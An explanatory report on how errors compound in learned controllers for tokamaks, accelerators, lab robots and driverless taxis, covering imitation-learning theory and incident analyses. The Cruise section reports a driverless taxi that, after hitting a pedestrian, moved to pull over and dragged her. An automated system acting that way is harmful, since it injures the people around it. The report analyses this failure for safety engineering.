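# Predicting multi-step failures of learned control agents in physical systems

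## What is a learned controller, and what is a multi-step failure?

A learned controller is a control program whose decisions come from a trained neural network. It reads sensors, computes a command and sends it to machinery such as the magnets around a fusion plasma, the coils of a particle accelerator or the motors of a robot arm. Engineers use learned controllers when a machine's equations are too slow to solve in real time or too complex to turn into a control rule by hand. Some failures of these controllers happen in a single step. In a multi-step failure, an early error changes the machine's condition, later commands respond to that change and make it worse, and the damage comes some time afterwards. The delay matters because each step is, at least in principle, a chance to notice the failure.

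### The closed loop

Control engineers call the machine and its surroundings the plant, and describe its operation with two equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

u(t) = policy(o(t))

An ordinary room heater has all of these parts. The right-hand column of the table describes a controller that Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) built for DIII-D, a mid-size fusion device in San Diego.

| Symbol | Room heater | Fusion plasma |
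|---|---|---|
| x(t), the state at step t | Temperature of the air, walls and radiator | Shape, position, current, temperature and density of the plasma; currents in the coils |
| o(t), the observation | The thermostat's reading | Readings from magnetic sensors and coil-current meters |
| policy | "Heat if below 19 °C" | The function that the neural network computes |
| u(t), the action | Heater on or off | Commands to the power supplies of 18 coils |
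| f, the dynamics | How heat moves through the room | The physics of the plasma and the coil circuits |
| One step | Perhaps a minute | 250 millionths of a second |

The loop is closed because each action changes the plant and so changes the next observation. A heater on a timer runs open loop, because it stays on for a set hour whatever the weather. Closing the loop lets a controller correct for small mistakes in its design. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that, in simulation, its plasma policy still responded appropriately after false offsets were added to its measurements, which suggests that the policy was reacting to the plasma and not replaying a memorised sequence. But the same loop can also make an error worse. A command based on a bad reading moves the plant, and the next reading comes from a plant that is already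 in the wrong state.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) defines a system's state, x, as the smallest set of variables that, together with the future inputs, determines how the system will evolve, regardless of how it got there. A past mistake can therefore affect the future only by changing x, and if it does, every later decision starts from a worse position.

The policy receives only the observation o, not the state x. For example, a thermostat beside a radiator can read warm while the far corner of the room is cold. The gap between o and x is wider in a plasma. Subbotin and colleagues point out that internal temperatures and pressures affect how the plasma moves, but that operators can rarely measure them in real time. A healthy plasma and one close to failure may therefore produce nearly the same readings.

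### Two ways to train a policy

Developers choose the size of the policy's network, and an algorithm sets its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) divides these algorithms by whether their feedback is scores for the controller's own behaviour or examples of an expert's behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, developers write a reward, a number that scores each moment of operation, and the algorithm adjusts the weights by trial and error to raise the total. Because failed trials could do harm, developers usually run them in a computer simulation before testing the policy on the actual machine, as *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) explains. Subbotin and colleagues used a simulator of the DIII-D plasma, with a reward of 1 when the plasma's outline matched a target shape and less the more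 the two differed. For their first controllers, each practice run began from different conditions, with a central temperature between about 12 and 58 million degrees and coil currents up to 100 amperes off. The simulator also added noise to the readings. A second network, which received exact values that no real sensor supplies, estimated the long-run reward of each action, and the algorithm shifted the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Training one controller took less than a day on 512 processor threads. The finished policy reflects the simulator's model of plasmas, including its errors.

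Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of a human operator, or an older controller, doing the job well. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers collect pairs of the expert's observations and actions, then adjust the policy's weights to bring its actions as close as possible to the expert's, measured for instance by the average squared difference. This needs no reward, which helps when nobody can write down a good one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. However, recordings of an expert who never lets the cup slip don't show what to do when it slips. *Physical AI* also notes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in closed loop, where the policy's own small errors can lead to situations that the recordings do not cover.

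### The parts of a multi-step failure

A multi-step failure begins with a trigger, an event such as a misread sensor, a poor command or an outside disturbance that moves the plant out of its ordinary range. The failure then propagates, as the altered state makes further bad events more likely, including poor commands from the controller itself. At some point recovery becomes impossible, and the failure then harms the machine, the experiment or people.

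The last chance to prevent harm may pass while the machine still looks healthy. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), adds up the time that any active protection needs: to detect the abnormal condition, evaluate it, transmit a signal, move the actuator, and bring the machine to its protected state. Protection can work only if this total is less than the time the hazard allows. The last chance has therefore passed once the time left before harm is shorter than the quickest effective response.

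Take an invented case. A learned controller runs a robot arm that fills glass vials with solvent and checks each filling on a balance.

1. The arm sets a vial down a few millimetres off centre. The glass leans against the casing, and the balance reads low.
2. Because the reading is low, the controller goes on dispensing, and the vial fills to the brim.
3. The arm lifts the vial and carries it over a hotplate towards the rack. Solvent runs down the outside and the grip begins to slip. The training contained no wet vials, and the arm keeps to its usual path.
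4. The vial drops on to the hotplate and the solvent catches fire.

The misplaced vial is the trigger. If someone had pressed the stop button during step 2, the only consequence would have been an overfull vial to clean up. Once the vial is slipping above the hotplate, pressing the button just leaves it hanging over the heat. No single command looks absurd on its own, since the arm is supposed to dispense more when the balance reads low.

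A multi-step failure differs from a single wrong output. If the network responded to an ordinary scene with one command that flung the vial across the room, there would be no sequence to foresee. A multi-step failure also differs from a component fault that the controller merely fails to correct, such as a jammed hotplate thermostat that ignites a flask the arm never touched. A fair test is to imagine the same trigger with the controller idle from then on. Nothing would burn in the case of the leaning vial, but the jammed thermostat would still start a fire.

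The test works less well for a plant that needs constant control. A plasma fails by itself without control, so the comparison has to be with a competent substitute controller, and the difference between making a fault worse and failing to correct it becomes a matter of degree.

### Three settings, and the time each allows

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. It runs in pulses, or shots. A disruption is a sudden loss of confinement that dumps the plasma's heat and magnetic energy into the surrounding structure. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites a count from JET, a large European tokamak, in which roughly 3 to 4 percent of routine shots had disruptions. According to *Identification and Characterization of a New Disruption Regime in ADITYA-U Tokamak* (2025),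 a disruption usually begins with an initiating event, followed by a precursor phase in which instabilities grow, a thermal quench that removes the plasma's heat, and a current quench that ends its electric current. For ITER, the reactor-scale tokamak under construction in France, *Aligning Thermal and Current Quenches with a High Density Low-Z Injection* (2025) gives a thermal quench time of around one millisecond and a desired current quench time of 50 to 150 milliseconds.

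Sabbagh, Berkery and colleagues (2023), in *Disruption event characterization and forecasting in tokamaks*, traced one chain of events on the American device NSTX. It started with a large-scale magnetic instability. Seven milliseconds later the plasma was moving vertically out of position, and at 12 milliseconds it was about to touch the wall. Its density fell below the warning level at 14 milliseconds, its current stopped following the requested value at 19, and at 28 the magnetic field at its edge had lost too much of its stabilising structure. The disruption followed more than 30 milliseconds after the initial instability. Physicists had earlier thought that the instability led directly to the disruption, but the analysis found five events in between. No learned controller was involved, but the failure developed over several steps, like the failures this report is about. The team expects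 30 milliseconds to be just enough time for ITER to set off its emergency system.

Tokamak control happens too fast for a person to do it. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) gives timescales ranging from about a millisecond for vertical movements to over a hundred milliseconds for adjustments to the plasma's internal profile. Human operators make their decisions between shots, and during a shot they rely on what they set up beforehand.

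In a particle accelerator, the corresponding harm is beam loss, in which particles stray from their path and strike the equipment. Each of the LHC's two beams carries 362 megajoules at its nominal settings. *Fast Failures in the LHC and the future High Luminosity LHC* (Lindstrom, Bélanger and colleagues, 2020) treats a sudden loss of more than 1 megajoule as critical, a threshold of less than 0.3 percent of one beam's energy. Once a protection system has confirmed a fault, removing both beams can take 278 microseconds, about three trips round the 27-kilometre ring. CERN therefore requires that no fast failure cause critical losses within ten trips, or roughly 0.9 milliseconds. Sakharov describes slower failures that evolve over seconds or much longer, and a controller that gradually nudges a beam off centre would belong with those.

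An automated laboratory, often called a self-driving laboratory, uses robots and instruments to carry out experiments while software chooses what to try next. A robot may drop a vial or leave a spill without detecting it, and *PREVENT* (2025), a paper on mobile robot chemists, lists toxic exposure, fire and explosion among the possible results. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) describes how instruments gradually drift and reagents age until a policy that assumes constant conditions no longer fits the physical system. *LabRobFail* (2026), which presents over 20,000 recorded robot trajectories for studying such failures, notes that many steps cannot be undone. The time available to intervene ranges from a second or two for a slipping vial to perhaps a whole night for a drifting balance, which is long compared with a tokamak. However, *Safe-SDL* (2026) observes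 that conventional laboratory safety assumes a person is present at the critical moments, and self-driving laboratories are attractive because they can run without one.

### Whether, by what path, and how soon

An operator of any of these machines may want to know whether a failure will occur, what sequence of events would lead to it, and how soon it would happen. People tend to call all three "prediction" without distinguishing them, though a method that works for one can be useless for the others.

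Predicting whether a failure will occur is meaningful only for a stated period, since over a long enough campaign one nearly always will. The prediction helps an operator decide whether to start a run. Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026) note in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* that most learned disruption predictors are of this type, indicating that a plasma seems to be heading for a disruption but not when. If the training data label every moment of a shot that ends in disruption as a positive example, the predictor is also trained to flag early stretches that may contain no sign of trouble yet.

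The time left until the disruption, T, determines which responses are still possible. Survival analysis estimates the whole distribution of T. Another approach estimates only the probability that T ≤ H, given the measurements so far, where H is the time that the intended response needs. H is short for firing an emergency system and much longer for bringing the plasma down in a controlled way. Koshizuka and Yaguchi judged their predictors at a deadline of 40 milliseconds before the disruption.

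Engineers who know the path to a failure can work out what to repair and which protection to put where. The path also affects how much warning they get. According to Koshizuka and Yaguchi, the signs of one common magnetic instability emerge over tens of milliseconds, while a build-up of impurities can take hundreds. But knowing the path isn't enough to predict when a failure will happen. The laboratory's engineers might understand that a leaning vial leads to an overfull one and still have no idea which night it will happen.

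### What "opaque" means

It would be convenient to read the answers off the controller itself. The DIII-D network is small enough to make the attempt look reasonable. It takes in 132 numbers, passes them through 256 intermediate units and puts out 18 commands, which makes about 38,000 weights. Leaving aside the final scaling, the entire policy is one line:

u = W₂ · max(0, W₁ · o + b₁) + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and the max replaces negative numbers with zero. Anyone who has the file can compute the machine's command with a pocket calculator. But the only explanation in the file for why one coil received more voltage at a given instant is that same calculation, a sum of up to 256 terms that each combine up to 132 readings.

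In the conventional controller at DIII-D, one program reconstructs the plasma's boundary from magnetic readings, another measures how far the boundary lies from its target at chosen points, and simple regulators turn those distances into coil commands. An engineer can explain, for example, that a coil received more voltage because the boundary at a certain point was two centimetres too far out. The learned controller skips the reconstruction. This saves time, which is a large part of its appeal, but it also removes the boundary estimate that an engineer would use to explain a command.

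Similarly, a plasma may change regime as its current rises, going from resting against a solid surface to a shape that magnetic fields hold clear of it. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) points out that classical systems handle this change by switching control laws, whereas a learned policy is trained to handle it. An engineer can find the line of code where the classical program switches, but the network has no such line.

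A controller is opaque when nobody can state the reasons for its decisions in terms an engineer could check, even though every weight is open to inspection. This is different from secrecy, since a supplier can publish the weights of an opaque controller or withhold those of a simple one. An opaque controller also need not be random. A fixed network like the one at DIII-D returns the same command whenever it receives the same readings, so a test that went badly once will go badly again if the readings recur. But engineers can't tell from the weights which untested readings would also lead to bad results.

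## How does a small error in the controller grow over time?

A small error grows when it moves the physical system to a state where the controller's next command is worse than its last one. Researchers call this compounding error. Whether it happens depends on how the system responds to an uncorrected deviation and how the controller behaves in states its training did not cover.

### One deviation, step by step

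Take a plant with a single state, x, that ought to stay at zero:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

With no command (u = 0), any deviation grows by 20 percent per step, as when a broomstick tips over on a still palm. A good controller, u = −0.9x, gives x(t+1) = 0.3x(t), which removes 70 percent of the deviation at each step. If every command is too high by 0.01, the state climbs from 0 to 0.01, then to 0.013 and 0.0139, and settles at 0.01/0.7, or about 0.014. The error recurs at every step, but the deviation stays small because the correction grows with it.

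Now suppose that a network learned this controller by imitation, from recordings in which the expert always kept x closer to zero than 0.01. Within that range, the network copies the expert perfectly. Outside it, the training did not determine the network's output, so we assume for simplicity that the network sends no correction. A disturbance then pushes x to 0.01.

1. The expert would send −0.009. The network sends 0, so its command is wrong by 0.009.
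2. The state moves to 0.012, further from anything in the recordings. The command is now wrong by 0.0108.
3. By step 20 the state has reached 0.38, and the command is wrong by 0.345.
4. At step 26 the state passes 1, a hundred times the original deviation.

| Step | x with the good controller and a constant error of 0.01 | x with no correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
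| 5 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.383 |
| 26 | 0.014 | 1.145 |

If each step took 250 microseconds, as at DIII-D, the 26 steps would last 6.5 milliseconds. Starting from a deviation ten times smaller would delay the crossing by only about 13 steps, and the same growth limits how far ahead anyone can predict such a run. In a real plant, the growth rate eventually changes when a coil reaches its maximum current or an interlock trips, and the failure may then spread to other equipment.

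The network's correction can be inaccurate and still reduce the deviation. With u = −kx, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − k, so it shrinks for any k between 0.2 and 2.2. A quarter of the expert's correction would be just enough. But an imitation score may contain no information about k. If the expert held x at exactly zero throughout the recordings, every value of k would fit them perfectly, because −k × 0 = 0. The score measures the error in the commands at the states the expert visited, while stability depends on how the commands change with the state.

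### The classical bound, and expert corrections

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard analysis of this problem. Let e be the probability that the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and let T be the number of steps in the task. At each step, the policy has a chance of about e of making its first mistake. In the worst case, it never returns to a state that the expert visits and gets every remaining step wrong. Since the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and lead to up to T more, the expected number of mistakes in this case is on the order of eT².

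With e = 0.001 and T = 100, a policy whose mistakes did not compound would make 0.1 mistakes per run on average, while the bound allows up to 10. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first number and quadruples the second. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

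They also proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers train a first policy on the expert's recordings and let it run. The expert then supplies the correct command for every state the policy reaches. The developers add these state-command pairs to the dataset, retrain, and repeat. In the scalar example, the second round would add states such as 0.012 and 0.0144, each labelled with the correct −0.9x, so the network would have training examples outside the original range.

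The guarantee becomes reT, where e is the error rate on the learner's own states, T is the length of the task, and r is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, r stays small however long the task is, but if recovery is impossible, r can be as large as T and the improvement disappears.

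Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no physical damage. They point out that when the dynamics are unknown, the only way to sample the states a policy will visit is to run it. Using DAgger on a plasma controller would mean letting a half-trained policy steer towards a disruption so that an expert could say what it should have done.

### When actions are continuous

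The quantity e counts any mismatch with the expert as a mistake. This makes sense for a choice between left and right, but a coil voltage can match the expert's to three decimal places and still count as a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, while the probability of an exact match stays at zero. Then e = 1, and the classical bound is T², which is more than the largest possible loss over T steps.

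They therefore asked how badly errors can compound when they are small but never zero. Their setting looks favourable to the learner because the policy sees the complete state without sensor noise, and the expert is deterministic and smooth, so similar states get similar commands. The learner receives n recordings, but does not know the plant's dynamics and cannot experiment on the plant or ask the expert for more recordings.

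The main theorem also assumes a strong form of stability. Take two runs of the same plant, x and x′, with different starting points and different commands. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

|x(t+1) − x′(t+1)| ≤ Cρᵗ|x(1) − x′(1)| + Σ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ|u(k) − u′(k)|

with the sum running over the steps k from 1 to t. In other words, the effect of every past difference dies away exponentially. The theorem requires this of the plant under the expert's control and also of the plant with no feedback at all. The scalar plant meets the condition under its good controller, with ρ = 0.3, but fails it when left alone.

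Even so, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that on some plants of this kind, any "simple" learned policy will in the worst case have an error in operation of at least C × 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable error on the expert's recordings, where C is a constant and T is the number of steps. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The bound applies up to a ceiling, which depends on how steeply and sharply the policy's commands may vary. A simple policy here is smooth and responds only to the current state, and its randomness, if it has any, does not depend on that state.

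If the plant can be unstable without feedback, the factor becomes 2ᵀ and the result is no longer limited to simple policies. If the state has enough dimensions, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid this factor in the worst case.

### Why a stable plant is not enough

The proof uses two plants that nobody could tell apart from the recordings. Each has two state variables, x and y, and two commands. With one choice of the free parameter, they are:

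Plant A: x(t+1) = 1.125x + 0.1875y + uₓ and y(t+1) = −0.1875x + 0.75y + u_y

Plant B: x(t+1) = −0.969x + 0.1875y + uₓ and y(t+1) = 0.75y + u_y

Both plants are stable without control input. Plant A is stable even though x is multiplied by 1.125, because a positive x drives y down and the falling y pulls x back.

In the recordings that show how the expert behaves near the target, x is zero and only y varies. The expert's commands there are uₓ = −0.1875y and u_y = 0 for both plants. A learner that copies them cancels the 0.1875y term, which was keeping plant A stable. That leaves only the learner's own response to a deviation in x, say uₓ = ax, and the recordings contain no example of that. Each step multiplies the deviation by 1.125 + a in plant A, or by −0.969 + a in plant B. The deviation shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1. That range is 2 wide and the two factors are 2.094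 apart, so no value of a works for both plants. With the best compromise, a ≈ −0.08, a deviation still grows by 4.7 percent a step, so one that starts at 0.01 passes 1 after about 100 steps.

The initial deviation comes from a separate region of the state space, where the expert's command follows a curve too complicated to determine exactly from a finite set of recordings.

Sending no commands would be safe in both plants, although it would imitate the expert poorly. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a version of their stable plant, random commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because the errors from random commands did not accumulate. They also found that a behaviour-cloned policy performed worse when run as training went on, even as its error on held-out recordings fell, so choosing the version with the best validation score would have meant choosing one of the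 worse controllers.

This is a worst-case theorem, so it shows that such plants exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics. A learner that did could avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilise the plant. Ordinary behaviour cloning can also avoid it if the expert recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path, because its error then grows only in proportion to T. For stable plants, the theorem doesn't rule out that more complicated policies could avoid the problem, such as one that switches between two responses at alternate steps or one that commits to several actions at once.

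### Acting in blocks, and disturbing the expert

Action chunking was already common practice in robotics. The policy takes one observation, predicts a block of commands, and executes some or all of them before it takes another observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that if a plant is stable without feedback, long enough blocks keep the error in operation within a constant multiple of the error on the recordings, however long the run. This works because the policy cannot react to its own mistakes during a block, so the plant's natural stability has time to remove them. The proof assumes that the predicted block would be stable in some imagined version of the plant, which need not resemble the real one. The blocks can be short, since the required length grows only with the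 logarithm of the plant's constants.

Without that stability, blocks make errors worse. If the first command in an eight-step block is wrong by 0.01, the deviation in the scalar plant grows to 0.036 by the end of the block. With a multiplier of 0.8 instead of 1.2, it would shrink to 0.002.

Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in simulated robots. On a task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer blocks raised the success rate sharply, but very long blocks lowered it again. The policy commanded positions and a fast lower-level controller moved the arm to them, so the combined system that the policy controlled was stable. Executing blocks severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner which had no such controller. A plasma that fails when left uncontrolled is more like the runner than the arm in this respect.

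The recommended remedy for unstable plants is to change the data. The expert controls the plant, but random noise is added to each command before it reaches the plant, while the recording keeps the command the expert intended. In the scalar example, noise of up to 0.05 would push x as far as 0.07 from zero, so the recordings would show the correct response over a range seven times as wide. The guaranteed bound on the error then grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially, provided that the dynamics and the expert are smooth, the expert stabilises the plant, and about half the recordings are free of noise. The noise also moves the plant furthest in the directions in which the policy's own errors would grow fastest, so it adds the most data where it is most needed.

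On HalfCheetah, noise injection did about as well as DAgger without running the learned policy during data collection. Larger noise helped, up to disturbances of about 0.4 on a command scale from −1 to 1. Recording the noisy commands instead of the intended ones ruined performance.

Machines differ in how much noise they can take. For a simulated humanoid, Zhang and colleagues set the upper limit so that the recordings still contained 80 percent of the possible time steps. The rest were lost because the expert fell over. Tokamak operators could not accept disruptions at anything like that rate to collect training data.

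### Do compounding errors explain why blocks help?

Robot developers had often credited the success of blocks of actions to reduced compounding error. If this were the whole explanation, it would suggest that compounding is severe in ordinary robot tasks. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this against another explanation, that the experts' actions depend on history missing from the policy's input. For example, a person demonstrating a task may pause before inserting a part. The last two camera frames don't show how long a pause has lasted, so a policy that receives only those frames may hover indefinitely. Executing a long block avoids this because the block includes the actions that follow the pause.

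The researchers trained policies for four simulated tasks, first on demonstrations from humans and then on demonstrations from automated experts whose actions depended only on information the policy could also see. With human data, action blocks of intermediate length did best. With the automated experts, the best length was a single action, or very close to it, in all four tasks. When they gave one automated expert artificial pauses and hidden plans, longer blocks became useful again.

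Compounding error appeared when data were scarce. On a furniture-assembly task with 100 demonstrations, blocks of four actions worked best even with the expert that had no hidden history. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the preference only slightly towards shorter blocks. Three rounds of a DAgger-style procedure, with 40 expert corrections each, also had a slight effect with the expert that had no hidden history and no noticeable effect with the history-dependent one.

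If missing history is the main problem, a longer memory should remove the need for blocks. Two tasks on real robots, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a tight bag, gave these success rates over 20 trials each:

| Task | Camera frames in memory | Blocks of 2 | Blocks of 4 | Blocks of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
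| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

The estimates are uncertain because they come from twenty trials (the 95 percent interval for the 90 percent figure is 70 to 97 percent), but in both tasks longer blocks helped the policies with short memories and hurt those with longer ones.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared blocks with policies that choose one action at a time but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. Across 90 simulated manipulation tasks, the delayed policies matched or beat the blocks. Blocks did reduce compounding error, but in many tasks the delay also reduced it, without committing the policy to a sequence. Where delay alone was not enough, they attribute the blocks' remaining advantage to "implicit ensembling". A policy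 that predicts blocks has learned to predict the same action from many different delays, so it behaves like a group of separately trained policies, which tends to be more robust than a single policy.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the earlier tool-hanging result may be due to a small dataset, or to an expert that succeeded only about 70 percent of the time, since keeping only its successful demonstrations can introduce a hidden dependence on history. I find this plausible, but it is still a hypothesis. The 2026 experiments suggest that severe compounding is unusual for robot arms with a few hundred demonstrations. They are much weaker evidence about systems that are unstable without feedback, where the theory predicts errors to grow fastest.

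### Learning in a simulator

The imitation argument does not apply to reinforcement learning in a simulator, because the policy is trained on the consequences of its own commands. If it lets a deviation grow from 0.01 to 1, the reward falls. With starting conditions as varied as those used for the DIII-D controllers, the state x = 0.38 would have occurred many times in training before the network controlled a real machine.

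But all of this practice is on the simulated plant. Simchowitz and colleagues show that two policies can each stabilise their own plant and destabilise the other's, even when both plants are stable by themselves. If one plant is the simulator and the other is the machine, a policy can pass every simulated test and still amplify errors on the machine.

Suppose the simulator has a multiplier of 1.0, the real scalar plant has 1.2, and the reward discourages large commands. Training might produce a weak correction, u = −0.15x. Deviations then shrink by 15 percent a step in the simulator but grow by 5 percent a step on the real plant, where a deviation of 0.01 passes 1 after 95 steps. More training in the same simulator would not reveal the problem, just as more recordings of an expert holding x at zero would not reveal k.

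A wrong simulator can still produce a good controller. The stronger correction, u = −0.9x, would keep the plant stable for any true multiplier between −0.1 and 1.9, so it could tolerate a large modelling error. Developers can also train one policy on several versions of the simulator. This could work for plants A and B, because reinforcement learning does not have to copy an expert and both plants are stable when the controller sends no commands. Training on several versions helps with the real machine only if at least one of them behaves enough like it.

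## How does a fault spread through equipment, protection systems and people?

The calculations so far involve one controller and one plant. In practice, there are also other controllers, protection systems and staff, and the sensors and actuators have limits. A fault can pass through any of these and return to the learned controller as a situation its training did not cover.

### Four routes

A disturbed plant can distort the readings its controller depends on, as when the leaning vial made the balance read low. In a tokamak, a plasma that moves suddenly induces currents in the metal wall around it, and the magnetic sensors pick up the field from those currents along with the plasma's own. The sensors are working properly in both cases, so a check for broken sensors would not detect the distortion.

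An actuator can also run out of range. In the scalar plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with the good controller u = −0.9x, suppose the power supply limits u to 0.1 in either direction. From x = 0.4 the plant still recovers, because each step adds at most 0.08 to the deviation and the supply can remove 0.1. From x = 0.6 each step adds at least 0.12, so the state climbs to 0.62, then 0.644. The plant can recover only from deviations smaller than 0.5. If another fault already takes up 0.06 of the supply's output, that limit drops to 0.2, and a deviation of 0.3, which the controller could have corrected before that fault, now ends in failure.

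Two controllers can work against each other. Suppose both act on the scalar plant, and each sends u = −1.2x without accounting for the other. Either one alone would bring x to zero in one step. Together they send −2.4x, so the next state is −1.2x, and a deviation of 0.01 becomes −0.012, then 0.0144. The deviation grows as fast as with no control at all, though each controller would get a perfect score if tested alone. Tokamaks are prone to such conflicts because several controllers share the same coils and heating systems, and engineers at DIII-D have had to plan for them.

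Finally, a protective action can create a new hazard, or more work than the people responsible can handle. For example, interlocks at the Paul Scherrer Institute's cyclotron in Switzerland protect the equipment by cutting the beam, but this leaves the controller with a machine in an unusual state. Detailed public accounts exist of two such cases on public roads, both involving driverless taxis.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

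On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres. Cruise (2024) gave California's utilities regulator a root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the several timelines in that filing into one.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
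|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal. While she crosses the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerates from about 9 to 22 km/h. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, in front of a Nissan with a human driver. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends braking and steering commands. |
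| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h. Its collision-detection system registers a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over, and drags her at up to 12 km/h. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop. |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest. |

Exponent describes the software that predicted other road users' movements before the impact as a deep-learning model. The model correctly predicted that the pedestrian would leave the taxi's lane in time, and the taxi kept accelerating. By 4.8 seconds before the impact, the predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the driving system did not account for that possibility. Exponent concluded that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. By Exponent's calculation, however, a braking command 0.78 seconds before the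 impact would have been early enough, and the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that point.

The impact left the pedestrian so close to the taxi that its lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, could detect only one raised leg. The collision-detection system therefore wrongly located her beside the taxi and classified the collision as a side impact. The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its response to a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place.

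The taxi stood still for a twentieth of a second before it began pulling over. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over. The pedestrian's body resisted the taxi's motion, which threw one wheel out of step with the others. This set off a malfunction monitor, and the dragging ended. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault, so inspecting the components one by one would not have revealed the danger.

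The dragging was a multi-step failure in this report's sense, because it would not have happened if the taxi had stayed still after its first stop. It is unclear whether learning contributed to the second movement. Exponent describes thresholds, severity levels and prescribed stopping manoeuvres, which suggests a hand-written procedure. But Cruise blacked out much of the description of perception and collision detection, and the wrong position came from the system that tracked objects.

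Cruise staff used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such a crash. Designers could have asked what would happen if the taxi moved after hitting someone it could not locate, even though few people would have predicted the full sequence. Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited briefly for remote assistance, and suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise vehicles for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved instead. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, records that Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles that November. Cruise acknowledged that the problem could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the vehicle's path.

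### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Vehicles from Waymo, another driverless-taxi company, did wait for people on 20 December 2025, and this caused problems. A fire at a substation had cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. A Waymo vehicle treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. It may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and it then waits for an answer before moving. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

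Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing to the state utilities regulator. Some traffic lights went dark as early as noon, and for several hours the vehicles crossed the affected intersections without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the vehicles' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some vehicles waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

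Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, and after more than 96 percent of these the vehicle drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Waymo also counted more than 7,000 dark signals that its vehicles crossed successfully that day.

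Queues explain why the trouble arrived so suddenly. In an invented example, ten assistants each take a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer ten a minute. Hardly anyone waits when eight requests arrive each minute. If that rate rises by half, to twelve, the queue grows by two vehicles every minute. After 55 minutes, 110 vehicles are standing still and the newest will wait 11 minutes for an answer.

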